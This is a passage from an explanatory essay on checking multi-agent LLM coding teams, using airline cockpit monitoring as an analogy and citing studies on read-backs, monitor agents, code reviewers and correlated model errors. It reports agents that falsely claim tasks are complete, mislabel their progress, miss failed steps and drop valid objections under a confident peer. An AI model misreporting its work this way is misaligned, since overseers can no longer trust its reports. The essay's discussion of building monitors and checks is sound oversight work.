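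Agents may also give in too easily. In a cockpit, rank has some influence (first officers catch fewer errors than captains), but Monan's reports suggest that confidence matters too. Some pilots of both ranks kept quiet because the other pilot seemed so sure. Hildebrandt expects something similar among language-model agents, which may adopt one another's framing and stop disagreeing before the evidence justifies it. One precaution is to require the planner to answer an objection by pointing to the user's requirement. If it can only restate its plan, the objection should stand.

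### Reporting what was done

Understanding an instruction doesn't guarantee carrying it out. In 71 of Monan's 417 incidents, the crew heard the instruction correctly, read it back correctly and then did something else. In 46 of those, the crew had misused the altitude alerter, a device in which pilots set their assigned altitude. After setting it wrongly, they tended to follow the device and disregard the altitude they had heard. A coder can similarly depart from the plan if it starts working from its own half-finished code. A correct read-back at the start would not reveal this, so the planner also needs a report at the end.

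Agents' reports about their own work are not very reliable. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) tested agents on simulated customer-service cases. The agents labelled each message with the stage the task had reached, and the researchers compared the labels with the actual state of the system. In the middle of a task, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 gave the right label only 6% to 12% of the time, and their wrong labels usually named a stage they had already passed. Once the task was complete, they were right in nearly 90% of cases. GPT-6 Astra's labels were always right mid-task, after the researchers removed some formatting that broke the rules, but it recognised that a completed task was finished only 48% of the time.

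Reporting a finished task as unfinished wastes time, but the opposite mistake can end the work too early. In one case, an agent declared a customer's connection fixed when the measured speed was 27.5 megabits per second and the target was at least 200. In a separate experiment more directly relevant to handovers, Wang and colleagues took away a tool the agent needed and assigned the remaining step to another system. False claims of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4%, although the task was just as unfinished as before. They made both changes at once, so it isn't clear which had the larger effect. The agents may have meant "my part is complete", and a coder's report should keep that separate from whether the whole task is finished.

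Some agents hardly report at all. Of the eleven models that Wang and colleagues ran on the full set of telecom cases, four attached the required label to about 10% of their messages or fewer. In a separate test, a reminder at the end of the prompt raised the share of correct reports by at most about nine percentage points. The program that runs the agents can at least detect a missing report and ask for it again. It also seems worth asking the coder directly which steps it skipped or changed and what it could not do.

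An agent may not detect that a step failed. In another of Zhang and colleagues' examples, an agent was sending new passwords to several employees. It tried to open a chat with Mark, but the chat with Mike stayed on the screen. The agent carried on as if it had succeeded and sent Mark's password to Mike. If asked, it would probably have reported that Mark had received the message.

For this reason, the most important part of a completion report should come from the program that runs the agents, not from the coder. The program can record which version of the plan the coder worked from, list the files the coder changed, and run the finished code on the examples from the read-back. The coder can add any skipped steps and obstacles. If the coder reports that the duplicates function is finished but the recorded output for 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 is 1, 2, 3, 4, the planner should rely on the output and send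 the work back.

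## Adding a cross-checking role

Read-backs and completion reports leave the checking to the same two agents that may have made the mistake. A developer can add a cross-checker, an agent assigned to check the others' work. In an airliner, the second pilot does much of this job, and researchers have counted how many errors that pilot catches.

### From "pilot not flying" to "pilot monitoring"

Airlines used to call the second pilot the "pilot not flying". Their manuals gave that pilot duties such as working the radio, moving the flaps and landing gear on request, and keeping the flight log, but seldom listed watching the aircraft as a main duty. Sumwalt, Thomas and Dismukes (2002), in *Enhancing Flight-crew Monitoring Skills Can Increase Flight Safety*, describe how US Airways changed the title to "pilot monitoring" to describe what the pilot should be doing. The airline's manual also made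 monitoring a primary responsibility of both pilots, including the one at the controls.

The US Federal Aviation Administration added monitoring to its guidance on cockpit procedures in 2003, and many airlines adopted the new title. A 2013 rule required airlines to train pilots in monitoring by March 2019.

The Flight Safety Foundation's *A Practical Guide for Improving Flight Path Monitoring* (2014) lists what monitoring can include: the aircraft's path and speed, its systems, outside factors such as the weather, and the other pilot's actions and condition. The guide distinguishes looking *for* something from looking *at* it. A pilot who checks deliberately knows what an instrument should show and looks long enough to take in what it does show. Cross-checking also requires comparing that reading with a second, independent source.

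Sumwalt and colleagues based their case for change partly on a 1994 study by the National Transportation Safety Board. The board reviewed 37 major American airline accidents from 1978 to 1990 in which the crew played a part, and found 302 errors. Seventy of these were failures to monitor or challenge another crew member, and 31 of the 37 accidents (84%) included at least one such failure. In 53 of the 70 cases, the crew failed to catch an error that the board considered a cause of the accident.

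The 84% doesn't mean that better monitoring would have prevented 84% of the accidents. The board studied only flights that crashed, not those on which a second pilot caught the error in time. The accident reports also lacked the detail to distinguish pilots who missed an error from pilots who saw it and kept quiet. That distinction matters for agents too, because a checker that misses errors needs better information or instructions, while one whose objections have no effect needs more authority.

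Audits of ordinary flights avoid the first problem. The Flight Safety Foundation's guide draws on more than 15,000 observations from the past decade. Crews whose monitoring the observers rated "poor" before take-off mishandled an average of 2.1 errors per flight, compared with 0.7 for crews rated "good". But the guide acknowledges that fatigue or overload could cause both poor monitoring and more errors. The same observers also rated the monitoring and recorded the errors, so one judgement may have influenced the other.

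### What an observer counted on 60 flights

*Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010) gives the most detailed count. Berman, an airline pilot, sat in the cockpit on 60 regular flights at three airlines and noted every deviation from procedure, however small. He recorded 899, an average of 15 per flight, with a range of 1 to 38. Of these, 391 involved monitoring, 194 checklists, and 314 operating the aircraft, such as setting a switch wrongly. Dismukes and Berman estimate that pilots deviated in well under 1% of the cases where they could have.

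Someone corrected 161 of the deviations, or 18%. Air traffic controllers made 17 of those corrections, and Berman, who had to speak up when safety was at stake, made 11. Pilots made 129, including some corrections of their own mistakes. They caught only about 100 of each other's deviations, or 11% of the total.

| Type of deviation | Number seen | Share corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong setting on the autopilot's control panel | 18 | 78% |
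| Checklist not started | 13 | 77% |
| Poor coordination with air traffic control | 33 | 76% |
| Aircraft system set wrongly | 62 | 52% |
| Error in using the flight management computer | 40 | 40% |
| Poor coordination between the pilots | 56 | 9% |
| Callout late or missing | 211 | 6% |
| Poor planning for contingencies | 57 | 5% |
| Required verification left out | 113 | 1% |

Dismukes and Berman suggest that pilots catch errors more often when the consequences are easy to see. A wrong autopilot setting stays on the panel for both pilots to see. But if a captain doesn't verify an altitude that the first officer entered correctly, the aircraft levels off where it should and nothing reveals the omission. Skipped checks between agents are just as hard to see, so the program that runs the agents should record whether each check took place.

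Many of the uncorrected deviations were trivial. For instance, a pilot might reasonably delay the callout "1,000 feet to go" to listen to a controller. But excluding all 211 late or missing callouts raises the share corrected only to about 22%. In a closer look at 31 of the flights, 89% of deviations had no visible effect, while 9% led to an undesirable situation such as a wrong airspeed. Other studies found higher correction rates, 36% in airline audits and 63% in a simulator, probably in part because they recorded fewer minor deviations. Each flight also had only one observer, so nobody could test how reliable the counts were.

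When monitoring, first officers caught 12.1% of the flying captain's deviations, while captains caught 27.9% of first officers' deviations. It isn't clear from the observations whether first officers noticed less or said less. In simulator studies that Dismukes and Berman cite, first officers tended to hint where captains gave commands, and they spoke up less when an error would embarrass the captain. Pilots of both ranks most often said they had stayed silent because the error was too minor to mention, and next most often because they hadn't noticed it. Rank is only part of the problem, since captains also let 72% of deviations pass.

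### Specific items, protected time and the power to stop

In August 2005, a Helios Airways Boeing 737 left Cyprus with its cabin pressure control set to manual, probably by maintenance staff. The crew missed the setting while preparing the cockpit and again during two checklists. The pilots passed out as the aircraft climbed, and it flew on autopilot until the fuel ran out. All 121 people aboard died.

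This crew had three chances to notice the same switch. Pilots who have seen a switch in the right position hundreds of times can look at it and see what they expect. *Designing a Better Error Trap* (Berman and Dismukes, 2010) describes a captain on one of the observed flights who looked at a switch that was off and answered "On".

Vague checklist items make this easier. At one airline, the single answer "Checked" covered four switches and two pressure readings. Dismukes and Berman suggest splitting such items and having the pilot state the setting or read out the number, although they acknowledge that a longer checklist also risks missed items.

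An agent's equivalent of "Checked" is the verdict "The code follows the plan." A better prompt asks for something the checker can get only by examining the code. For the signs question, it could ask which line gives zero a sign of 0, and what the program returns for the list 3, 0, 2. A script can then run the code and compare the output with the checker's answer.

The checker also needs its own source of information. In an incident report from the Flight Safety Foundation's guide, a first officer entered data for a new runway and accidentally changed the flap setting from 3 to 1. The captain questioned the setting before take-off, but the first officer glanced at the data and confirmed the wrong number. The captain had watched the original entry "thinking that I was verifying it". An agent that reads only the coder's summary is in a similar position, so a cross-checker should receive the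 requirement and the code itself.

Pilots monitor badly when they have other things to do. In a study of 200 incident reports that Sumwalt and colleagues cite, 89% of monitoring errors occurred while the pilot was doing another task. US Airways responded by moving work such as approach briefings to quieter parts of the flight. It also told both pilots to concentrate on altitude during the last 1,000 feet of a climb or descent.

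A developer can overload an agent by asking for bug fixes, documentation and an edge-case check in a single prompt. The closest equivalent to protecting a pilot's checks from radio interruptions is a separate model call that only does the checking. The coder should also leave the code unchanged until the check is finished. Otherwise the checker may approve an outdated version.

A cross-checker's authority is harder to establish in a cockpit than in software. On 11 of the 60 flights, the approach to landing was unstable at some point, meaning the aircraft's speed, height or engine power was outside the airline's limits. The rules required crews to abandon the landing if the approach was still unstable at a final checkpoint. One crew did so, and eight landed anyway. The monitoring pilots often left out the callouts that should have prompted the captain or first officer to abandon the landing.

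Some captains try to make it easier for the first officer to challenge them by telling the officer before the flight to expect mistakes and point them out. Between agents, the program that blocks edits when the coder objects can also block them when a cross-checker objects. The checker shouldn't necessarily be able to rewrite the code too, because reviewers sometimes object to programs that work.

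### How the monitor agent works

Lyu and colleagues placed a cross-checker, which they call a monitor agent, between the planner and the coder. It runs on the same model as the rest of the team and works as follows:

1. **The monitor receives the plan,** including the list of smaller requirements.
2. **It explains the plan.** Its prompt asks it to define the core concepts, explain phrases about quantity, split complicated steps into smaller ones, and work through three edge cases. These instructions follow the five error patterns that the researchers had found in failed runs.
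3. **The coder writes the program from the explained plan.**
4. **The monitor reads the program.** It judges whether the code follows the core concepts and handles the edge cases in the explained plan. It doesn't run the code.
5. **It returns any mismatch to the coder, which revises the program.** This check happens only once, so the monitor never examines the revision.

For example, when MetaGPT's plan left out how to handle an empty substring, the monitor added the missing logic and examples, and the coder then wrote a correct program.

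The coder never repeats the plan or states how it understands it, so this experiment tests cross-checking rather than read-back. The planner also doesn't see the monitor's explanation. Suppose the monitor wrongly takes "remove all duplicates" to mean keeping one copy of each value. It will pass that reading to the coder, then approve the resulting program because it matches the explanation. Sending the explanation to the planner before coding would let the planner object, and comparing the code with the user's requirement would add a second safeguard.

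Lyu and colleagues tested the monitor as part of a larger repair that also reworded the question. They applied the repair to the questions on which their search had made each team fail. The repaired teams solved 512 of these 860 questions, or 60%, with results ranging from 40.0% to 88.9% depending on the team, model and problem set. Teams using GPT-3.5 solved 68% and those using GPT-4o solved 52%, which suggests that stronger models have less to gain.

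For one team, Self-Collaboration with GPT-3.5, Lyu and colleagues broke the results down by cause. The repair solved 83.9% of the failures they had attributed to the planner-coder gap, 57.1% of those attributed to faulty plans, and none of those attributed to ambiguous questions. They suggest that the monitor's explanation may have corrected some of the faulty plans. But the team might also have solved some of the questions with those plans on another try, without the repair.

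### Would the failed questions have passed anyway?

Lyu and colleagues treat the success rate without the repair as zero, because the original teams had failed every question in the set. But ten failures in a row don't rule out a success in the next ten attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, ten attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)¹⁰, and at least one of ten new attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰.

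| Chance of success per attempt | Ten attempts all fail | At least one of a fresh ten succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 82% | 18% |
| 5% | 60% | 40% |
| 10% | 35% | 65% |
| 20% | 11% | 89% |

A team that solves a question once in ten tries would solve it 65% of the time if given another ten attempts, with no repair at all. Even a 5% chance per attempt would produce a "repair" rate of 40%, the lowest figure in the study.

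The search made such bad luck more likely because it could select the same question up to 15 times, rewording it each time. If the team has a 20% chance of solving the question on each attempt and the rewording makes no difference, there is about an 82% chance that all ten attempts fail in at least one of 15 rounds. The question would then count as a failure, even though the team would usually solve it within ten attempts.

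Luck may not explain the whole result. Some of the questions probably had almost no chance of success, and a re-run would have left those unsolved. The proportion is unknown, so the comparison needs a group in which the original team retries the same failed questions. If the original team solved 30 out of 100 on a re-run and the repaired team solved 60, the repair would account for about 30 of the 60.

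The study's tests with parts of the repair removed partly answer this. They used GPT-3.5, and none included an untreated re-run. Teams with only the code check achieved about 40% of the full repair's effect. Those teams also had fresh attempts, so the 40% includes whatever luck alone would have solved. If the code check did no net harm, luck can account for at most about 40% of the full effect, and the code check for anywhere from none to about 40%, apart from random variation between runs.

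The remaining 60% came from explaining the plan and rewording the question. Rewording may have helped partly because it replaced the bad wordings the search had picked out. The evidence for explaining the plan is stronger, at least for MetaGPT, which gained more from it than from rewording.

Lyu and colleagues also reran the whole search and compared how many failures it found in the original and repaired teams. This is a fairer test because both kinds of team were equally exposed to chance failures. The repaired teams had up to 85.7% fewer failures, though that largest drop, for PairCoder with GPT-4o on HumanEval, was only from 14 failures to two. For Self-Collaboration, the reductions ranged from 28.6% to 53.8%. The repair as a whole seems to have helped these older models, but the second search doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the monitor.

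### What reviewers add in newer coding teams

More recent experiments mostly test reviewers, which examine the code after the coder writes it. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 write programs for 116 medium and hard contest problems. A reviewer that couldn't run any code then received the problem and the draft, and returned either the same program or a corrected one.

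| Writer | No review | Claude reviews | GPT-5.5 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% (3 fixed, 3 broken) | 82.8% (3 fixed, 13 broken) |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% (26 fixed, 5 broken) | 84.5% (21 fixed, 6 broken) |

The percentages are the share of problems solved, and the brackets show how many failing programs the review fixed and how many working ones it broke. Review clearly improved GPT-5.5's drafts, but it either made no difference to Claude's drafts or made them worse.

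Each reviewer worked on the same drafts that had produced the "no review" scores, so an unlucky first run can't explain the gains. But a reviewer that can replace the whole program also gets its own attempt at the problem. Claude solved 91.4% of the problems by itself and 89.7% when reviewing GPT-5.5's drafts, so the pair did no better than Claude alone. The experiment doesn't show whether Claude found errors in the drafts or largely solved the problems from scratch.

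The 13 programs that GPT-5.5 broke also show the danger of letting a reviewer overwrite code. A more cautious rule would keep the draft unless the reviewer can name an input on which the draft fails and the output it should produce. The program that runs the agents can test the draft on that input, and someone can check the reviewer's expected output against the requirement.

Adding more reviewers doesn't necessarily improve results. In *Adversarial Review*, Qiu and Gill (2026) compared several arrangements on 105 contest problems, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 for every role. The model solved 77% of the problems whether it wrote the code alone, criticised its own code or had one separate reviewer, and 75% with two reviewers. MARS, a 2025 design in which a fifth agent combines the verdicts of three reviewers, reached 82%.

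Qiu and Gill's own method reached 87% with one reviewer and one critic. The reviewer writes an assessment of the code, the critic checks it, and the two exchange comments until they agree or reach a limit of five rounds. The coder edits the program only after this exchange, and the process then starts again with the new version. Some of the gain may come from the extra revisions, since the coder can revise several times but had only one chance with a single reviewer. The gain of ten percentage points is also only about ten or eleven more solutions on 105 problems.

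The same method did worse than a single reviewer when Qiu and Gill had agents review 100 real code changes and compared their comments with those of human reviewers. In one case, the critic raised a bug that the reviewer had missed. The reviewer replied confidently without citing any code, the critic gave in, and the final review left out the bug. In another case, the critic accepted the reviewer's doubtful concerns and added one of its own, so the final review contained several weak comments.

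Qiu and Gill changed the prompts so that the critic had to agree, cite code that contradicted the reviewer, or state a concern without such evidence. In the third case, the reviewer had to cite code that confirmed the alleged bug or drop the claim. The method's score rose from 0.457 to 0.533, where 1 is a perfect match with the human comments. A reviewer working alone scored 0.495. They developed the new prompts after examining cases from the same test, so the gain might be smaller on new code. Still, requiring evidence is a simple precaution against agents that agree too readily.

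Results from everyday software work are less encouraging. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026) cites a study of 3,109 proposed code changes that found a lot of noise in agents' review comments. It also cites evidence that teams using agents sometimes reached decisions faster, but without better reviews. *When Single Agent Is Enough* (2026) points out that systems that divide a review among specialised agents, one for each aspect of quality, take longer to run and are more complicated.

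Verification has received little attention in research on coding teams. Of the 114 studies covered by *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems for Code Generation* (2026), nine reported problems with verification, most often that the task was not validated at all. The number may be low because few researchers looked for such problems.

A review can also fail unnoticed, because the call may time out or the reviewer may receive only part of the code. *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents* (2026) proposes counting a review only if the system can show that the reviewer received all the material and returned a usable answer. The study deliberately introduced faults to examine three ways its own software could record a failed review as a success. One had surfaced only during live data collection. The program that runs the agents should therefore record a missing or incomplete verdict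 as "not checked" and hold the code until a review has taken place.

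## When the checker runs on the same model as the coder

A program can detect a missing verdict, but it can't distinguish a sound approval from one given by a checker that made the same mistake as the coder. The risk of a shared mistake is greatest when all the agents share weights, as they did, including the monitor agent, in Lyu and colleagues' teams. How much this matters depends on why the coder misunderstood the plan.

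Sometimes the coder lacks information that the planner had. In the signs question, the user stated the rule for zero, but the planner left it out of the plan. A checker with the same weights can restore the rule if it has the user's requirement in its context, because the coder's mistake came from missing information and not from the model.

In other cases the model itself tends to misread a phrase. If it nearly always takes "remove all duplicates" to mean keeping one copy of each value, the coder will read back that meaning, the planner will confirm it, and a checker on the same model will approve the program, so a user who meant something else will get the wrong list.

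A developer can usually tell these cases apart by opening several fresh sessions with the model, giving each the full requirement but no plan, and asking what the code should return for the failing input. If nine out of ten answers are right, the coder probably lacked information. If nearly all of them contain the same error, another agent on that model is unlikely to catch it. If about half are wrong, a second session has a fair chance of noticing the error.

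### The arithmetic of shared misreadings

Suppose a coder misreads 10% of its plans and a checker overlooks 20% of those misreadings. If the checker's errors are independent of the coder's, 2% of the plans become wrong programs (0.10 × 0.20).

Now suppose the checker shares 60% of the coder's misreadings and always passes those. Out of 1,000 plans, the coder misreads 100. The checker passes the 60 it shares and 8 (20%) of the other 40. That leaves 68 wrong programs, or 6.8%, more than three times as many as before.

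In general, if *m* is the share of plans the coder misreads, *h* the share of those misreadings that the checker has in common with it, and *v* the share of the rest that the checker overlooks, the share that survives is

*m* × [*h* + (1 − *h*) × *v*].

All the figures are invented, but they help to compare possible improvements.

| Checker | Wrong programs per 1,000 plans |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
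| Shares no misreadings, overlooks 20% | 20 |
| Shares 60%, overlooks 20% of the rest | 68 |
| Shares 60%, overlooks only 5% of the rest | 62 |
| Two checkers that share the same 60%, each overlooking 20% of the rest | about 62 |
| Shares 30%, overlooks 20% of the rest | 44 |
| Shares 30%, overlooks 50% of the rest | 65 |

Making the checker more careful, or adding a second one just like it, hardly helps, because the 60 shared misreadings always get through. Halving the number of shared misreadings helps much more. But a developer can lose that advantage by choosing a checker that differs from the coder but is bad at checking, as the last row shows.

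Overlap also makes an approval less informative. If neither checker raises false alarms, a program that the independent checker approves has about a 2% chance of being wrong. With 60% overlap the chance is 7%, not much better than the 10% before checking.

Nobody seems to have measured *h* for a planner-coder team, but measurements of how often people, programs and models fail together give some idea of what to expect.

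### When people make the same mistake

Members of a human crew can make the same error even though they don't share weights. In the LaGuardia incident that Foushee and Manos describe in Billings and Cheaney, two of the three crew members heard 240 instead of 340, and the first officer, who had read back the right heading, said nothing during the turn.

The first officer had another chance to speak up when the controller asked for the aircraft's altitude and heading. He reported 6,000 feet and 240, apparently without remarking that this wasn't the heading he had read back. The controller, who presumably could see the turn on radar, made the correction. The captain later complained that company procedure required the first officer to call out such a deviation.

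This is one captain's account, but it shows why counting votes is a poor defence against a shared error. A vote in that cockpit would have chosen the wrong heading by two to one. Comparing the two pilots' instruments would have worked better, since one was set to 340 and the other to 240. A difference like that gives the crew a reason to ask, even though it doesn't show who is right.

Software engineers have tried to avoid shared errors by having different people write the same program. In N-version programming, several independently written versions run on each input, and the system uses the majority answer. The method depends on the versions failing on different inputs. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether they do, using 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch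 an interceptor missile.

The programmers were students at two universities who worked without communicating. Each version had to pass 200 tests before the main trial, which used a million random inputs. Knight and Leveson found that the programs were individually extremely reliable, but that two or more failed on the same input substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the study. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it.

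Programmers working separately can still write code that fails on the same inputs. Some inputs are harder than others, and people with similar training tend to take the same shortcuts. Both explanations apply to language models, which learn from much of the same text.

### Where models from different makers fail together

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding tools in place of students. They combined five tools, 23 models and three programming languages into 69 configurations, of which 48 produced a program that passed the 200 entry tests. Over the next million inputs, 27 of the 48 programs never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently.

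Using a different tool made little difference. Among pairs of faulty programs from the same tool, 34 of 52 (65%) failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 87 of 158 (55%) among pairs from different tools.

Most of these shared failures came from one geometry mistake. Two conditions in the specification depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Checking this requires finding the smallest circle that contains the points, but many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest containing circle has a radius of 5, while the circle through all three has a radius of 13. A program with this mistake would wrongly report that the points don't fit inside a circle of radius 6.

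The specification was clear about this. The programs used a familiar formula where the task needed a less familiar one, much as a coder may give "duplicates" its usual meaning. A reviewer from another company could easily expect the same familiar formula, but running the program on those three points would still expose the mistake.

Majority voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 inputs for single programs to 131 for groups of three. But one bad program, with 10,469 failures, accounted for more than half of the total, and voting is very good at removing an outlier like that. It couldn't remove the mistake that programs shared, so the worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs.

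This was one specification, so it may not be typical. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, used 224 contest problems, twelve models, five programming languages and three styles of prompt. They discarded programs that failed a few basic tests, put the rest into groups of three, and took a majority vote on each test. They then compared how much voting helped with how much it would have helped if the programs had failed independently.

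Groups of three programs written by one model achieved 27% of the improvement in success rate that independent failures would have produced, and groups from different models achieved 44%. Mixing models was the most effective kind of variety tested, but it still achieved less than half of that improvement.

The programs failed together most on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input. On ordinary tests, 66% of pairs shared significantly more failures than expected by chance, and on edge cases 72% did. This is a problem for planner-coder teams because plans also tend to leave edge cases vague.

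Programs that fail different tests can also contain the same error. On one problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most used a grid's overall dimensions and ignored how the values were arranged. A developer who looks only at which tests failed may therefore think two models are more independent than they are.

The evidence is mixed on whether the problem will shrink as models improve. In this study, which didn't include the largest current models, the stronger models had less in common with the others than the weaker ones did. Two studies of question answering found the opposite.

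In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. In another collection of 349 models, where questions usually had ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% expected from random choice.

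Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, by 2 percentage points in the first collection and 7 in the second. Both figures are adjusted for accuracy, and the second is also adjusted for features such as architecture and size. More accurate models also had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. Perhaps good models get the easy questions right and miss the ones with a tempting wrong answer. A program can be wrong in many more ways than a multiple-choice answer can, so the results may not transfer directly.

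The 60% in this study and the *h* in the earlier formula measure different things, although the numbers happen to match. Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models got wrong, while *h* covers all of the coder's misreadings, including those the checker would have got right. If a checker got half of the coder's misread cases wrong, and made the same mistake as the coder in 60% of those, *h* would be 30%.

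### Models judging their own work

Asking a model to reconsider its answer without new information can make the answer worse. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Huang and colleagues in which this kind of self-correction lowered accuracy. It also cites Kamoi and colleagues, who traced the weakness to error detection, the job a developer gives to a checker.

Models also tend to rate their own text too highly, as Panickssery and colleagues found in 2024. A model might favour a program because it resembles what the model would have written, which is self-preference, or because the model misread the task in the same way as the coder. In either case a bad program gets a good mark, and using a different model as the judge seems the obvious remedy.

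It is only a partial remedy, according to Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They wanted to know whether judges also favour other models that make similar mistakes. Simply counting how often two models agree would not answer this, since two very accurate models agree most of the time just by being right. Their measure corrects for that:

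similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

Take two models that each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors were independent, they would agree on 82% of the questions, 81% where both are right and 1% where both are wrong. If they actually agree on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18, or 0.5. (The full version also uses the probabilities that the models assign to each option.)

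Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the written answers of 39 others, without seeing the correct answers. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this correlation is legitimate, because good models resemble good judges, but after allowing for accuracy the correlations were still between 0.35 and 0.65. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version of the questions, scoring 51% against 41%.

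Like Kim and colleagues, they found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. If that continues, switching to another company's model will help less over time.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, measured what a checker adds to a solver. They calculated the share of accepted answers that were correct and subtracted the solver's own accuracy. If a solver gets 70% of its problems right and 85% of the answers the checker accepts are right, the gain is 15 percentage points. In practice, the solver would keep trying until the checker accepted an answer.

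Across nine sets of problems in areas such as logic, mathematics and general knowledge, checkers from a different model family produced the largest gains, and models that checked their own answers produced the smallest. More accurate models were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or from models in the same family. Older models, such as Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, gained more from checking their own answers than newer ones did.

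Lu and colleagues suspect that the newer models already check their work while solving a problem, so an extra check by the same model mostly repeats that work. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in 1% to 2% of the older models' answers. The study covered open models of up to 72 billion parameters and included no programming tasks, so it is weaker evidence about current coding agents.

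### Same-model and different-model code review

Code reviews offer a more direct comparison, but different findings don't prove that two models have different blind spots. In *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), two model families reviewed the same code change, and each found defects the other missed. As the paper acknowledges, neither family reviewed the change twice under the same conditions, so the differences could just be ordinary variation between runs.

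In Song's experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 short pieces, ten each of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, and planted five errors in each. Claude, GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models then reviewed them in fresh sessions. Two Claude sessions shared 52% of their findings on average, while Claude and the other models shared 37% to 46%. So a second session with the same model finds some new errors, but a different model finds more.

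| Reviews | Planted errors found, out of 150 |
|---|---|
| One by Claude | 56 |
| Two by Claude | 64 |
| One by GPT-5.4 | 64 |
| One by each | 85 |

A mixed pair of reviews clearly did better than two Claude reviews, but not significantly better than two GPT-5.4 reviews. On the 29 pieces with complete data, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and the GPT-5.4 pair found 76. GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer, in which case being different from the author contributed little.

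Claude was slightly better than GPT-5.4 at reviewing Claude's own code samples. Claude found 37% of the planted errors and GPT-5.4 found 40%, but Claude's findings were more precise. 47% of them matched a planted error, compared with 36% of GPT-5.4's. GPT-5.4 also had the original request, which Claude didn't. On the tutorials, every outside reviewer scored higher than Claude.

An outside reviewer can also raise false alarms of its own. Song attributed about 9% of the other models' false alarms to gaps in their knowledge, and in most of those the reviewer claimed a real feature or tool didn't exist. A coder that trusted such a review would remove something that worked.

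The experiment has serious weaknesses. A program matched the findings to the planted errors partly by comparing words. The error descriptions were in Korean, but 20 of Claude's 30 reviews in the main comparison were in English, which may have made Claude's totals too low. Song also couldn't check Claude's records against the original outputs. The main comparison used one of the more favourable combinations of runs. In other combinations, mixed pairs found 45% to 57% of the errors, and two Claude reviews found 30% to 43%.

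Xiang and colleagues counted working programs, so their results are better evidence of whether a same-model review is worth having at all. GPT-5.5's review of its own drafts added 15 solutions overall, compared with 21 for Claude Opus 4.7's review. The self-review was also cheaper and faster, at about $0.12 and 29 seconds per problem compared with $0.25 and 74 seconds.

GPT-5.5 was a worse checker for Claude's drafts than Claude itself, since it broke more programs than it fixed. In the cases Xiang and colleagues read, GPT-5.5 tended to replace a working design with a new one, while Claude tended to repair a single fault. They didn't count how often each happened.

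Claude's drafts took 86 seconds to write, and GPT-5.5's took 39. Xiang and colleagues think Claude may have caught most of its errors while writing. Lu and colleagues give the same explanation for why newer models gain little from checking themselves. On this view, a same-model review is most useful when the coder works quickly and checks little, and a different model is most useful when it is at least as good at the task as the coder.

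Nogueira and colleagues found something similar when they combined programs. Their best single model, GPT-OSS, was right 98% of the time and the best mixture of two models 97%, so variety didn't make up for adding a weaker model.

### Ways to make the checker more independent

The ranking below is based on the strength of the evidence for each option and its cost. It is a judgement, because no study compares all six options in the same team.

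| Rank | Change | What it helps with | Evidence | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run the code on examples with known answers | Any misreading that changes those answers | Strong for the cases tested | Low once the examples exist |
| 2 | Give the checker the requirement without the plan | Conditions that the planner dropped | Mostly indirect | Very low |
| 3 | Start the checker in a fresh context | Influence from the coder's earlier reasoning | Weak | Very low |
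| 4 | Use another model family | Some misreadings that come from the model | Moderate, with mixed results on code | Moderate |
| 5 | Ask a person | Doubt about what the user wants | Little direct comparison | High |
| 6 | Give the checker a different role prompt | What the checker looks for | Very weak for independence | Almost none |

**Executed tests** come first because running a program requires no interpretation. If the function returns 1, 2, 3, 4, the record will show that output however the agents interpreted the task. But the expected outputs shouldn't come from the coder's model, which may repeat its misreading. The user's examples are the best source, and edge cases need the most attention because models from different makers often fail on them together.

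A checker that sees the original requirement may notice what the plan left out. Withholding the plan at first helps, because a wrong plan can lead the checker to misread the requirement in the same way.

Song's results on giving the reviewer the original request are mixed. On code, GPT-5.4's combined score for finding errors and avoiding false alarms was 37% with the request and 30% without it, but over all three kinds of work the request made almost no difference. Claude scored slightly lower in fresh sessions with the request than in those without it. But most of the planted errors were probably visible in the work itself. A well-written function that keeps one copy of each value contains no such visible error, so a reviewer without the requirement has nothing to object to.

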